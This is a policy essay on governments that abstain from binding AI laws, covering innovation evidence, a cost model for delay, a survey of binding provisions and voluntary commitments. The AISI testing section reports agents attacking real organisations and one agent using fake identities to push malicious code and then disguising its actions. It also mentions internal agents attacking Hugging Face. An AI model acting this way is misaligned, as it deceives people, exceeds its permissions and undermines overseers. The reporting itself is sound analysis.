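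Developers' decisions to abandon AI systems are another source of evidence. *To Build or Not to Build?* examined 91 publicly reported cases in which organisations did so, and found legal or regulatory concerns in about 40% of them. Most of these organisations had already released the system, and the concerns often involved privacy or anti-discrimination law. In a survey of practitioners, legal concerns played a part in only one of 17 projects that they had abandoned or thought they should have, while technical and data problems affected 14. The survey is tiny, but it suggests that technical and data problems stop most unbuilt AI systems before legal objections arise.

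For frontier models, the best evidence is still the Centre for the Governance of AI's study of delayed releases. It found that data protection law had delayed some models in Europe, but found no strong evidence that the AI Act had.

### Is the choice between regulation and innovation a false one?

The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025) contrasts JD Vance's claim that regulation had left the EU "late to the race" in AI with the work of Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Bradford accepts that Europe is far behind. At the time, European companies made up less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American companies 73%. But she argues that strict digital rules are not the main cause.

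She gives four other explanations. A European start-up has to expand across many national markets, while an American one begins with a single huge market. European capital markets offer less money for growth. Harsh bankruptcy laws make founders afraid to fail, and the EU has done less than the United States to attract foreign talent.

The GDPR researchers' own figures support her point about capital. Since 2013, investors have raised 137 venture funds of more than $1 billion in the United States and only 11 in the EU. The dates also support her case, because Amazon, Google and Facebook were all founded between 1994 and 2004, long before the GDPR. Europe did, however, already have a weaker privacy directive from 1995.

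Bradford also disputes the assumption that regulation can only reduce innovation. A company that has to meet a new standard may invent a better product, which economists call the Porter hypothesis. In 2021 Apple began asking iPhone users whether apps could track them. Meta said the change would cost it billions of dollars a year, while Apple's own advertising revenue rose sharply. Because Apple made the change voluntarily, the example shows that protecting privacy can be profitable, but it doesn't show that a law requiring it would have the same effect.

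Critics often respond by counting the companies that have left. *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025), published by EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, reports that 40 of the 147 "unicorns" (start-ups worth over $1 billion) founded in the EU moved abroad, mostly to the United States. This is weak evidence against Bradford, because she would also expect founders to move to California to find investors.

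The evidence on small firms is a much stronger reply. Luis Garicano, an economist and former member of the European Parliament, collected it in his newsletter Silicon Continent. According to studies he cites, about a third of the apps in Google's app store left after the GDPR, and half as many new ones arrived. Websites used fewer outside technology suppliers but tended to keep the largest, which increased market concentration by 17%. Google and Facebook gained most. Bradford acknowledges that the GDPR has burdened small companies, though she notes that some of the lost apps may have been copies of others.

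Garicano's evidence also shows a limit of Bradford's argument, because a new rule can widen the gap between Europe and America even if capital markets explain most of it. Legislators deciding on a bill need to know its effect, not the main cause of a gap that built up over decades. Regulation can also worsen market fragmentation, one of the causes Bradford identifies. The GDPR, for example, lets member states set their own privacy rules in 15 areas.

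Bradford argues persuasively that a country can have both strict digital laws and a strong technology industry, but her critics also argue persuasively that a badly designed law can hurt small firms and help the largest ones. The argument that regulation harms innovation is therefore much stronger against a broad AI law than a narrow one. The GDPR applies to almost every business that handles personal data, whereas California's law on frontier models imposes its main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The start-ups in the venture capital studies would be exempt from such duties, though they could still suffer if a law delayed the models they build on.

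### Did abstention attract investment?

Large investments have gone to countries without a general AI law. American technology companies promised the UK £31 billion in September 2025. Later that year Google and Microsoft announced investments of $15 billion and $17.5 billion in India.

But countries with such a law have done well too. In February 2025 Emmanuel Macron, the French president, announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France, where the EU AI Act had been in force for six months, though most of its duties did not yet apply. France has almost the same population as Britain and was promised about three times as much. The comparison is rough, because the French figure includes more investors and longer-term plans, and promised money does not always arrive. France also has plentiful nuclear power to supply data centres. Even so, the prospect of complying with a general AI law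 evidently did not deter these investors.

Other cases support the same conclusion. California has stricter rules for frontier models than most American states, and most leading developers still have their headquarters there. In Australia, the partners of OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking approval for large data centres in late September, more than two months after the prime minister promised mandatory standards.

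To show that a country attracted an investment by not passing a binding AI law, researchers would need evidence such as a company's internal comparison of two similar countries, in which AI law decided the choice. Investment announcements don't provide this, and neither do the official estimates in Australia and New Zealand, which measured the value of AI as a whole. Data centres are also a poor test, because a company can build one in a country without selling a risky model there. The absence of a binding law might matter more to small start-ups, whose choices rarely make the news.

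The concern that binding rules would harm innovation is therefore plausible for some rules, but it has not been shown to justify having none. The governments that relied on it had ample time to commission their own study, and could have used it to ask start-ups which draft duties would make them move or close.

### Existing law covered users better than developers

The claim that existing law was enough held up best where an identifiable company had harmed identifiable people. Britain's privacy regulator got Snap to assess its chatbot more fully, and American authors won $1.5 billion from Anthropic under ordinary copyright law. The claim was weakest on what developers must do before anything goes wrong. Japan's advisers could not name an existing law that covered a loss of human control over AI, and Australian law did not clearly require OpenAI to report its agent's break-in.

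*AI Regulation in Telecommunications* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found similar gaps in the telecoms rules of ten countries. These rules deal mostly with unauthorised access and data breaches, and seldom mention problems particular to AI, such as model drift, in which a system becomes less accurate because conditions have changed since its training data was collected. The study's lead author works for India's telecommunications department, and the study appeared in the same year that India's government declared a new AI law unnecessary.

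However, a law can cover AI without mentioning it. An operator with a general duty to keep emergency calls working breaks that duty whether a flawed model or a broken cable causes the failure. The gap is more serious when the operator bought the model from a developer that had no duty to disclose the model's weaknesses.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Governments that cite uncertainty describe only half of the Collingridge dilemma. They cannot yet foresee a technology's effects, but the technology will be harder to change once they can.

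Suppose a few schools begin using an AI tutor. The education ministry could easily restrict it, but nobody knows how it affects children's learning. Ten years later, researchers find that pupils who use it write poorly without help. By then schools employ fewer teachers, publishers have stopped printing textbooks, and exams are designed for pupils who have the tutor. The ministry now has evidence of harm, but acting on it would mean rebuilding the school system.

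Legislatures also move more slowly than developers, which scholars call the pacing problem. Carvão and colleagues observe that this makes the dilemma worse, because many risks of generative AI became apparent only after it was in wide use.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong, rather than a general rule of acting early or waiting. For AI, that could mean a law with an expiry date, or one that lets a regulator update technical thresholds. It could also mean restricting a use before people depend on it and lifting the restriction if the evidence is reassuring.

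Governments can also learn by applying a law, rather than only by waiting. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* that nobody can remove all legal uncertainty before a law applies, and that some of it is useful. The AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate. Developers, doctors and regulators work out what this means for software that reads hospital scans only when they have to agree on a test. The Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out systems under supervision, and regulators can pass what they learn to the European Commission.

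This argument is theoretical, and the researchers do not measure how much anyone has learned. They also cite surveys in which companies say legal uncertainty makes them hesitate to invest. The EU's experience partly supports the governments that waited, because the EU set dates for its high-risk duties before the technical standards were ready and then had to postpone them. But the EU could correct this mistake by amending the law, and Collingridge favoured decisions that can be corrected.

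### When does waiting pay?

An example with invented numbers shows what the uncertainty argument depends on. Suppose a rule written today would be badly drafted and do 10 units of harm to society, while a rule written a year from now would do only 4. An AI accident that does 100 units of harm has probability *p* of happening during that year. A rule already in force would halve the harm from the accident.

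Waiting saves 10 − 4 = 6, but it allows harm that the rule would have prevented. That harm is 50 if the accident happens, or 50 × *p* on average, where *p* is the probability of the accident. Waiting is better only if 50 × *p* is less than 6, so *p* must be below 12%.

| Probability of the accident | Average total cost of a rule now | Average total cost of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 + 2.5 = 12.5 | 4 + 5 = 9 |
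| 12% | 10 + 6 = 16 | 4 + 12 = 16 |
| 20% | 10 + 10 = 20 | 4 + 20 = 24 |

If the possible harm is 1,000 instead of 100, the rule would prevent 500, and waiting is better only if *p* is below 1.2%. So a government can have good reason to delay regulating AI in shop advertising and still be wrong to delay regulating models that might help cause a pandemic.

The result also depends heavily on how well the rule works. If it would prevent only a tenth of the original harm of 100, waiting is the better choice as long as *p* is below 60%. So doubt about whether any known safeguard works is a much better reason to wait than doubt about whether the danger is real.

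This simplified example gives the delay an end date, but Britain and Singapore did not set one. If a second year of waiting would reduce the cost of the rule only from 4 to 3, the extra year is worthwhile only if that year's risk is below 2%. The example also assumes that waiting leads to a better rule, which happens only if somebody uses the time to learn how to write one. Singapore did some of this by testing AI applications.

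The example also leaves out entrenchment, which could make next year's rule weaker or harder to pass. On the other side, it leaves out harm from the rule itself beyond bad drafting, such as the loss of access to frontier models that British ministers fear. It also includes only one rule, when a government could choose a less costly one. Suppose a duty to report incidents would cost 1 today or 0.5 next year, and would prevent a tenth of the harm of 100. Waiting is then better only if *p* is below 5%.

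The hardest problem is that nobody knows *p*. If the harm is 1,000, a minister who puts the risk at 0.5% should wait and one who puts it at 3% should act, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to show who is right. The calculation does show that uncertainty alone doesn't justify waiting, because a minister must also believe that the risk is small compared with what the country will gain from a better law.

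### Did governments act when their own conditions were met?

Japan came closest to setting a condition for regulation in advance and then acting on it. Its advisers had reserved regulation for cases where voluntary efforts would not work. After some companies failed to cooperate, an outline of an amendment adding binding orders and penalties appeared, less than 15 months after the AI Promotion Act came fully into force. But the government had not said in advance how much non-cooperation would lead it to regulate, and the Diet has not yet passed the amendment.

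Britain set the most detailed conditions for legislating, in February 2024, and has the weakest record of acting on them. At least two of them now look close to being met. Existing regulators cannot order a frontier developer to test a model for hacking ability, and officials worry that companies might stop cooperating with voluntary testing. But ministers can still say they are not confident that a law would reduce risk without unduly harming innovation. The conditions were written by a Conservative government, though, which lost power five months later. Labour promised a frontier AI law without adopting those conditions, and has not kept that promise.

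India said it would pass a new law only if one were "absolutely necessary", but the government has not published which gaps in existing law would make one necessary. Singapore passed a law on election deepfakes before it named any criteria for legislating, and it has not said how it will apply those criteria to a general AI law.

Australia's government changed course without having said clearly what would make it do so. The Medicare breach exposed a gap in the existing law that the government had relied on, but by then the prime minister had already promised a bill.

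The Trump administration called for restraint "at this early stage" but never said when that stage would end. Canada's AI minister argued that it was hard to act alone while the United States and China rejected constraints, which made Canada's timing depend partly on other governments. New Zealand's cabinet said it would consider further regulation only to unlock innovation or deal with acute risks, but did not define an acute risk. Israel's policy left the decision to each regulator. Switzerland set a date instead of a condition, which makes its commitment easier to check. The government is due to publish its draft amendments by the end of December.

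## What abstention leaves in place for the most capable models

A country without an AI law may still have dozens of official documents about AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, by Josephine Schwab and colleagues, is the fullest count of how many of these documents are binding. It covers 19 countries and the EU. The researchers estimate that none of these is home to a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. The sample includes eight of the ten governments that declined a general AI law. The other two are the United States, which was left out because it has frontier developers, and New Zealand.

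### What twenty jurisdictions require

Five researchers searched statute databases, official gazettes and the websites of ministries and regulators for documents published by 30 July 2026. They kept a document if it defined general-purpose AI, or a subtype such as generative AI, or if its rules dealt with risks specific to such models. For each relevant section they recorded who had to do what, and what would happen to anyone who didn't. Anthropic's Claude proposed many of the entries, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. When a complete search found nothing, the team recorded the absence, which distinguishes a country with no reporting duty from one nobody had checked.

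| Area of oversight | What the researchers looked for | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk assessment | Duties to look for dangers to a whole sector or society | Fewer than a quarter of provisions require anyone to share the results with a named authority |
| Evaluation and verification | Duties to test a model or check claims about it | 6 of 136 provisions are in binding law |
| Prohibitions and monitoring | Bans, and ways of detecting breaches | 56% of the 127 bans do not specify who would notice a breach |
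| Serious incident reporting | Duties to notify somebody after serious harm | 3 of 27 provisions set both a deadline and a consequence for failing to report |

The researchers found 382 provisions in 101 documents, and 85 of the provisions (22%) were in binding law. The EU and Brazil had more than half of those 85, while ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own.

The 22% is a poor guide to how strong the rules are, because the researchers made one entry per section, so a long guideline counts for more than a short statute. They also based their four areas partly on the EU AI Act, so the EU was likely to score well. The totals are also of little use for judging how countries regulate frontier models. In Britain, for example, 12 of the 44 provisions are binding, but all 12 are in the Online Safety Act and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none puts a duty on the provider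 of a general-purpose model.

None of the eight abstaining governments in the sample imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Schwab and colleagues conclude in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU does, but their detailed results also count Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act as a binding duty that applies to whoever built the model. Korea is not among the eight because it passed a law.

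Most of the testing provisions are also undemanding. Of the 136, 90 provide for self-assessment, and the great majority name a type of test without defining a failing result. Only two provide for measuring how much a model adds to what a person could already do. A tester might give some novices a model and others only a search engine, then compare how far each group gets with a biology task. A government worried about weapons would want this comparison, but both provisions are in documents with no legal force of their own (an EU code of practice and a description of AISI's methods).

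### Why rules on use miss what training fixes

The binding rules that abstaining governments do have mostly cover how people use AI. Such rules work well for a biased hiring tool, because the employer chooses the tool and can stop using it. But a general-purpose model gets its abilities in training, and every product built on the model inherits them.

Suppose a developer trains a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. A bank uses the model to answer customers' questions, and a shop uses it to write product descriptions. Both can obey every rule on their own use of AI without discovering the dangerous ability, and neither could remove it if they did. A criminal who uses the same model to break into a hospital's computers commits an offence, but the police can act only once the attack has begun.

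Rules for customers also don't apply to a model that has no customers yet. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal agents communicated and collaborated before attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Because the agents were internal, any duty to test or contain them would have had to fall on OpenAI.

However, developers also add safeguards outside training, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and they can strengthen these filters after release. A government could require such a filter on any chatbot sold in its country without interfering in how the developer trains the model. This would not work for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the filter.

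### What the study left out

Schwab and colleagues excluded companies' promises, court rulings, and anything concerning defence or national security. Excluding promises leaves out much of the testing that takes place. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research examine frontier models before release by agreement with developers, although evaluators complain that access is inconsistent and that they get days rather than weeks. Developers can end these arrangements, so excluding them doesn't weaken the conclusion about binding duties.

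Court rulings are binding, but they rarely require developers to test their models. Indian judges have ordered people to stop making deepfakes, and a Munich court has held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics. A developer can obey these rulings without checking whether its next model can help someone make a weapon.

The exclusion of national security matters most, since a government may have powers over dangerous models that it has never published. In June 2026 the United States, which is outside the sample, used an older power, export controls, against two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. It covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company complied by switching both models off for everyone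 (Siddiqui, 2026, *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI*). The government was concerned about a way to get round the safeguards and use the models to search for software flaws. Anthropic objected that the problem was minor and that competing models had it too.

The government later lifted the restrictions. It also asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners so that the government could assess the model, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

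A government with no AI safety statute took a commercial product off the market worldwide within about a day. Few other governments could do the same, because export controls work only on companies within a state's reach. Schwab's conclusion therefore holds for published civilian law in countries without frontier developers, but it does not show what a security service might be able to do.

### The record of voluntary commitments

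With so little binding law, most governments depend on what developers have promised. The most ambitious promises date from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twenty companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three Chinese firms, agreed to define in advance which risks would be intolerable and how they would respond if a model reached that level of risk. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not reduce the risk below that level.

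Each company sets its own limit, so it can keep the promise by choosing a loose one. The signatories also promised to publish their safety frameworks, a promise that is easy to check and takes little effort to keep. By November 2025, eight of the twenty had not published theirs, including all three Chinese companies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

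In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through its Hiroshima Process. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a reporting framework based on the code. Companies answer a questionnaire about matters such as how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. Common questions make companies easier to compare, but the OECD does not audit the answers, and companies can choose not to take part.

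*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is more systematic. It scores 16 companies on eight commitments made to the White House in 2023, using only what the companies had disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

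A zero means that outsiders have no evidence that the company kept its promise. A company with good security could still score zero, because companies have good reason not to describe their defences in public. The researchers recommend disclosures that a third party can verify, which for security would probably require a confidential inspection.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, published grades that seven experts had given nine companies for their safety practices. Anthropic came first, but the industry as a whole was failing to address "existential" threats, according to AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026). Krishan (2026) reports in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that the institute also found companies reversing their bans on military use and their positions on red lines.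 The grades are opinions about safety in general and don't measure only whether companies keep their promises. But the reversals matter because a company that withdraws a promise before acting against it hasn't technically broken it.

Voluntary promises have still done some good. Outsiders could score developers against them, and many developers published safety frameworks before any law required it. California could then require its largest developers to follow their own frameworks.

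### AISI's tests in July 2026

Testing by a government body can reveal much more than a company's published promises. In July 2026 AISI was testing seven models on hacking challenges in simulated networks. To measure the most they could do, it gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from.

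AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations, 19 times in all. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions, both in a single run. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs. Those runs were not fully independent, since some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. But AISI acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

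The test conditions explain some of this behaviour. A few task descriptions contained errors that led the agent to think it could not succeed by the intended route, and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. But it also behaved this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. In its early analysis, AISI found mixed evidence on whether the agent understood that its targets were real. On 23 October AISI published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 attempted the attack on the software project.

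AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. It then worked with GitHub, where the agent had posted its code, to remove what was left, tightened its own controls on internet access, and continued to investigate with Anthropic and OpenAI. However, it could not order Anthropic to correct the model, hold back a release or look for similar behaviour elsewhere. Of the eleven jurisdictions in Schwab's sample with an AI evaluation body, only the EU has given that body power to act on what it finds.

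More power over developers would not have solved every problem. AISI was running the agents, so a law that required only developers to report incidents would not have covered this one. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents at around the same time. In all twenty jurisdictions, each reporting duty requires one organisation to report on what it controls, and no body is responsible for comparing reports from several developers to see whether their models are failing in the same way. In October, the US government's Super Intelligence Force assigned an official, Emil Michael, to set up incident-reporting mechanisms (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

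### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has provided the best recent evidence that a developer will delay its own work for safety when no law requires it. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts in line with human intentions. No incident prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The company also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

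Amodei called a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the pause and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. The estimated effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. By January its staff will probably have found better methods than they had in November, and the new model will benefit from them.

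Anthropic's other new measure could have a larger effect. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable AI. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such waits would delay superintelligence.

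| Wait before each new model can help with AI research | Delay until AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months, for a wait of 60–90 days | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock explain that developers would continue their research with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and even the 60-day wait is much shorter than that.

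Both sets of estimates are highly uncertain, and they don't confirm each other because they come from the same model. The AI Futures Project wants AI research to pause as soon as possible. More importantly, the figure of two to three days doesn't measure whether the delay achieved what Anthropic said it was for. If six weeks of security work stopped a foreign state from stealing the model, the delay would have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same date.

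The delay does not bind other companies, or Anthropic itself next time. Anthropic first sold shares to the public 11 days before the announcement, raising $81 billion, and shareholders may object to later delays. In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already criticised voluntary slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that "we need predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

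Amodei has also called for binding rules, including mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, independent evaluators inside companies, and a government power to block dangerous models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails. Their support weakens the argument that binding rules would necessarily be hostile to the industry, although such rules can favour large developers over small ones.

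### What can a country without a frontier developer do?

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks that countries without frontier developers should concentrate on how people and organisations use AI. In Schwab and colleagues' summary, he argues that the EU has repeatedly delayed its AI Act and that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile. He argues that international agreements cannot bind the US government, because it regards control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity. European technology rules once spread abroad while few politicians were paying attention, but he thinks AI is now too prominent for that. He also thinks that attempts by countries without frontier developers to restrain frontier development are now counterproductive.

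Schwab and colleagues reply that most of these countries already do what Leicht recommends, since most of their rules concern the use of AI. They think governments can close gaps in their own laws without waiting for an international agreement. A country that bans a use of AI could appoint someone to look for violations, and one with a testing institute could attach consequences to the institute's findings. Governments can require companies that want to sell them AI to provide evidence of testing, as Japan does. They could also share incident records with the EU's AI Office, which can demand information from developers and restrict a model's sale in the EU.

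Others doubt that such measures would address the greatest dangers. Lifland argues that reducing the risks from superintelligence to a very low level would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter, so the United States would probably need an international agreement. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development. Amodei puts more weight on American law and considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

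Part of this disagreement comes from treating the sale and training of a model as one problem. On sales, Schwab's case for acting now is stronger than Leicht's case for leaving developers alone, because even a small country can place light requirements on the models sold to its residents.

The sceptics are right about training, since Kenya, for example, cannot stop a training run in California. Only the government where the developer works can do that directly. An agreement between the United States and China could reach most frontier developers, but each government would still need domestic powers to enforce it. The employees' statement also acknowledges that the technical tools do not yet exist.

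There is little evidence on how well national rules would work. Schwab's team studied legal texts and did not observe whether anyone obeyed them. The EU's investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic should be a better test. If both companies comply with the AI Office's demands, Leicht's view that enforcement is politically fragile will look too pessimistic. Smaller countries will have little reason to expect better results on their own if the EU retreats under American pressure.

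### Reporting, testing and the power to stop a release

To oversee a frontier model, people outside the company need to learn about serious incidents, test the model before release, and be able to stop the release if the results are bad. The arrangements used in place of binding laws provide these to very different degrees.

| Arrangement | Reporting serious incidents | Testing before release | Stopping a release |
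|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | The company decides when and whom to tell | The company tests the model itself or invites outsiders | The company can stop, and can change its mind |
| A testing institute without legal powers | It can publish what it finds in its own tests | Yes, if the developer provides the model | No |
| Sector regulators | Only incidents covered by their own laws, such as leaks of personal data | Only for products that need their approval | Only for products or uses in their field |
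| Courts | Evidence may emerge years later | No general duty | Sometimes, if a claimant can show actual or imminent harm |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, with a deadline | The developer publishes its own assessments | No |
| US export controls | No | No duty, but officials can use the threat to gain time for tests | Yes, at least for foreign users |

Voluntary arrangements have worked best for testing. AISI's July tests, for example, revealed behaviour that a company might not have published on its own. But the developer still controls the testers' access.

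Incident reporting works much less well when it is voluntary, because a company that reports promptly gets bad publicity that a silent competitor avoids. A legal duty would remove most of that disadvantage without requiring a government laboratory. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in Schwab's study had a binding requirement in force for AI providers to report serious incidents. Australia's planned regulator would help fill this gap, but the country's parliament has not yet received a bill.

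No voluntary arrangement can give anyone outside the developer the power to stop a release. The EU can restrict a model in its own market, and China can refuse approval for a public chatbot. The United States can cut off foreign users through export controls, but it used that power in June to protect its own national security. Other governments can't count on it to block a model that threatens them but not the United States, or to keep a model available when their own defenders need it.
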